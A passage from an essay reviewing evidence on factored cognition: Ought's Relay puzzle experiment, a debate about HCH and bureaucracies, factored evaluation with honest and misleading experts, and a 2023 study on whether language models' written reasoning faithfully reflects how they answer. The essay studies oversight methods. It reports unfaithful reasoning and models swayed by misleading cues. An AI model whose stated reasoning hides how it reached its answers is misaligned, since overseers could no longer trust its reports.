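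Another commenter, who had worked on many engineering teams, explained why dividing work into small pieces might not be enough. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but they have to explain things to each other constantly and end up knowing many of the same things. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once someone notices that the customer needs something slightly different. If 100 people each had a tenth of the time, nobody would know enough to see such solutions. Empty Chairs posed a smaller version of this difficulty because someone had to notice that a small table would do.

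Wentworth's description of the experiment is second-hand and differs from the published account. He recalled five-minute turns, though he was unsure of the figure, but the turns lasted ten minutes. The difference matters because, with the illustrative reading and note-writing times used earlier, a five-minute turn would leave only 30 seconds to work on the puzzle.

A participant had also told him that progress was mostly not cumulative, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Goldhaber and Evans report no such player. They describe people quickly building on each other's work on Prize Strings and making significant progress on Empty Chairs, although they picked these chains as illustrations. If the participant's story is true, some of the four successes didn't depend on earlier turns, and the result is worse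 for factored cognition than the totals suggest. The complaint about messy notes does match the published account.

Wentworth added that he heard about the "then-upcoming" experiment from Christiano in the summer of 2019 and immediately expected it to fail, but the relay games that Goldhaber and Evans describe had ended in November 2018. Christiano was probably talking about Ought's later work, so Wentworth's expectation does not count as a successful prediction about Relay.

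### Identical copies and shared goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that companies are a poor guide to what copies of an AI model could do together. People in a bureaucracy have their own interests, whereas identical copies trained to carry out a task should have much less internal politics.

Wentworth answered that the process can go wrong even if nobody has bad intentions. Suppose someone deep in a tree ignores their question and instead argues persuasively that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Each person above then decides whether to pass the message on. The catchiest messages travel furthest, whether or not they are true, so those that reach the top of an enormous tree are the catchiest of a vast number.

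Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, thought that Wentworth had not justified applying lessons from human institutions to HCH. Dai argued that economic theories mostly attribute the inefficiencies of firms and markets to the different interests of the people in them, and that most of these inefficiencies disappear from the models without that assumption. Wentworth replied that even if everyone wants the same outcome, an organisation still needs information about what things cost and who contributed what.

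A commenter supported him with an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The residents had spent hours each week negotiating rules, until they agreed that anyone could do anything but would pay the house a dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of infection. They had trusted each other all along, yet the price greatly reduced the need for negotiation. Dai accepted that gathering such information takes a lot of work, but pointed out that HCH has unlimited free labour to do it. He was also sceptical of HCH, but wanted to know why shared goals and unlimited labour would not be enough.

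The relay experiment is some evidence for Wentworth's side. The volunteers had no departments or budgets to defend, and they still struggled to hand over their work. But they differed widely in skill and had little practice, so copies of one well-trained model may not have the same trouble.

Shah also argued that a company has to teach its procedures to every employee, while developers can train one model in an elaborate procedure and then copy it. Wentworth accepted this, but said that such procedures should then be central to the proposals, and that researchers should be testing them on people now. Shah suspected, without much confidence, that relay players would have done significantly better with a procedure agreed in advance. In a 2019 update that fits this guess, Ought reported that participants in its experiments had not developed good general strategies by playing, and that a few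 people would need to work on strategies intensively.

Finally, Shah argued from size that after 100 rounds of iterated amplification in which each agent asks two sub-questions, the model approximates a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that he saw no reason to expect the trend to reverse. Shah agreed that size helps only if each larger group of copies does at least slightly better than a smaller one. They nearly agree about small groups, since Wentworth thinks a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he does alone. Ought did not compare groups of different sizes, so the relay experiment cannot show whether that gain would continue in larger groups.

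### A failure that both sides expected

Before anyone played, Shah predicted in writing that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person to solve Shlegeris's original example, the puzzle about rearranged cubes. If one person needs five hours, the relay would need more than 250 hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns. Wentworth congratulated him on a correct prediction.

The match is looser than that because Ought used much shorter puzzles. Shah had called a 45-minute puzzle "much more doable" and was unsure how large the slowdown would be. He imagined that the fifth player might ignore the earlier work, see the solution and leave an algorithm for later players to program. Relay also didn't test anything close to a 50-fold slowdown. The longest chain, with 41 turns, used at most about 12 times the puzzle's estimated solo time.

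Still, Shah did not need a good result from Relay to remain hopeful about factored cognition, which makes a bad result weak evidence against him. Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose Wentworth's view implies a 95% chance that players solve few puzzles, and Shah's view implies 80%. Someone who starts out undecided and then sees few solutions should give Wentworth's view a probability of

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

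If the players had instead solved most of the puzzles, the same person should have given Shah's view a probability of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%, a much larger update than the failure justified.

Ought may have accepted this trade-off. Shah recalled that Ought concentrated on the hardest cases. Another commenter thought Ought tried things that would support a case for safety if they worked, rather than things that would rule out factored cognition if they failed. But supporters who expect most experiments with people to fail also need to say which failure would change their minds. For Shah, it might be skilled players doing badly even with 30-minute turns and practised procedures. He would have been significantly more optimistic about turns of that length, and he puts a lot of weight on practised procedures, so this failure would count against his view much more than Relay does.

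### A line or a tree

Relay also differs in structure from HCH, the arrangement Christiano proposed. Relay players work in a line, and each can see everything that came before. In HCH, a person sees only their own question and the answers to the sub-questions they ask.

People have to read less when they work in a tree instead of a line. The last player on Pandigital Step Numbers inherited the work of 40 others. In a tree of 40 people, where everyone above the bottom level asks three sub-questions (1 + 3 + 9 + 27), nobody has to read more than one question and three answers. So the growing notes that slowed some chains were partly caused by working in a line. Goldhaber and Evans acknowledged that Relay will be less relevant if tree-structured work turns out to be important.

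But players could build something like a tree within the line by writing self-contained requests in the shared document, as Shlegeris had suggested. They could not always find such requests to write, and a tree does not remove that difficulty, because anyone who asks a question that a stranger can answer must first work out which parts of the context the stranger needs.

Ought's experiments with actual trees did not go much better. Short reading questions took hours to answer in Mosaic, and Ought concluded that splitting up any interestingly complex task this way required extremely large trees.

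### Splitting up the checking

Ought switched to factored evaluation in March 2019, partly because of the size of the trees. Factored evaluation splits up the checking of an answer instead of the work of producing it. Checking is often easier, as with a completed Sudoku. If experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, factored evaluation also avoids reproducing their work in small pieces. Evaluation also suits AI training better, because a judgement between two answers can serve as a reward, while a demonstration gives a model one good answer but no measure of how much worse its own answer is.

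In the first version, a judge had to answer a question about an album review but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One answered honestly and the other tried to mislead the judge, but neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each again got two competing answers, and a new judge chose between them in the same way.

When Ought reported on the project later that year, it had not shown that this worked reliably. One tree took up 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 participants over more than two months without reaching a decision. Ought then changed the rules so that the experts agreed on a single branch to explore.

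In January 2020, Ought published a simpler experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert:

1. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it, which the expert had to be at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false.
2. The expert built an argument for the claim. In the one-level version, quotes from the review supported the claim directly. In the two-level version, quotes supported several smaller claims, which in turn supported the main one.
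3. A different expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.
4. Judges saw one step each, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged each step.
5. Ought combined the estimates for each step and accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

As a baseline, some judges saw only the claim. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of 51 claims. The arguments improved on this:

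| | Claim only | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Claims classified correctly | 55% | 65% | 69% |

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the rule for combining estimates and the pass mark after seeing the data, separately for each column. Ought also reported two other settings for two-level arguments, which gave 59% and 55%. The results also do not show that two levels work better than one.

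The judges disagreed widely about the same steps. The best setting for two-level arguments dealt with this by using almost the lowest estimate for each step and requiring it to be above 23%. These arguments received about 32 judgements on average, so one very sceptical judge could be enough to get a claim rejected. The rule rejected nearly all the false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones.

Some errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. The review made their age clear in several places, including a mention that one was a college graduate, but the opposing expert could not fit this into a short quote. This is close to the engineer's objection, since the judges needed information that nobody could easily pass to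 them in a small piece.

The film-review experiment is better evidence about self-contained sub-tasks than Relay, because its judges worked in isolation and Ought had a baseline for comparison. It modestly supports the idea that people can check an argument in pieces. But experts who had read the whole review divided up the arguments, so the experiment did not test whether people can divide arguments well without seeing the whole.

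In a public question-and-answer session (AMA) in August 2022, four days after Wentworth's post, Ought's staff said that choosing the right task for their early experiments had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, they could not easily tell whether the mechanism did not work or whether a simpler task would have been a better test. They also considered their findings brittle and unlikely to hold in practical use. These answers agree with Goldhaber's reading of Relay and undercut Wentworth's, which depends on the method itself being at fault. They also leave supporters of factored cognition with little positive evidence from those early years.

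### Decomposition by language models

By then Ought was applying factored cognition in Elicit, its AI research assistant. To find out whether a medical study was double-blind, for example, a system might ask whether the participants knew who received the treatment, and separately whether the researchers knew. It could then keep splitting the question about participants until a model only had to decide whether a given paragraph mentioned a placebo. The system's designers can work out this division in advance because researchers ask the same question about many studies.

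In 2019, Ought had begun training GPT-2, an early language model, to break problems into parts on its own. To estimate the number of cells in a tiny frog, for example, the right steps are to find the volume of the frog and the volume of one cell, then divide the first by the second. GPT-2's steps matched those of people 15% of the time on such estimation problems. On other questions, which required combining several facts, a system that split each question and looked up the parts on Google answered about 30% correctly.

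Four years later, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, measured the drawbacks and benefits of isolation. They gave an early Claude model 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compared three methods: reasoning step by step, writing and answering sub-questions in one continuous text, and answering each sub-question in a separate context without seeing the original question.

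They also tested whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning it reflected how the model really reached its answer. In one test, they inserted mistakes into the reasoning. If the final answer stayed the same, the model was probably not relying on the written reasoning. In another, they added misleading cues, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after inserted mistakes | Accuracy lost to misleading cues |
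|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 points |

The last two rows come close to the controlled comparison that Relay lacked, since both methods use sub-questions and the main difference is whether the model sees the whole task while answering them. Answering them in isolation lowered accuracy by about four points but made the model much harder to mislead. That accuracy was still slightly above the 79.7% that the model reached with worked examples and no written reasoning.

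Stuhlmüller had hoped for a similar benefit from short, separate pieces of work. But the model could answer these questions in one go, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not test whether splitting up a task lets a group do what no single member could. The million-move Towers of Hanoi solution by Meyerson and colleagues came closer to such a test, although they had divided the task themselves.
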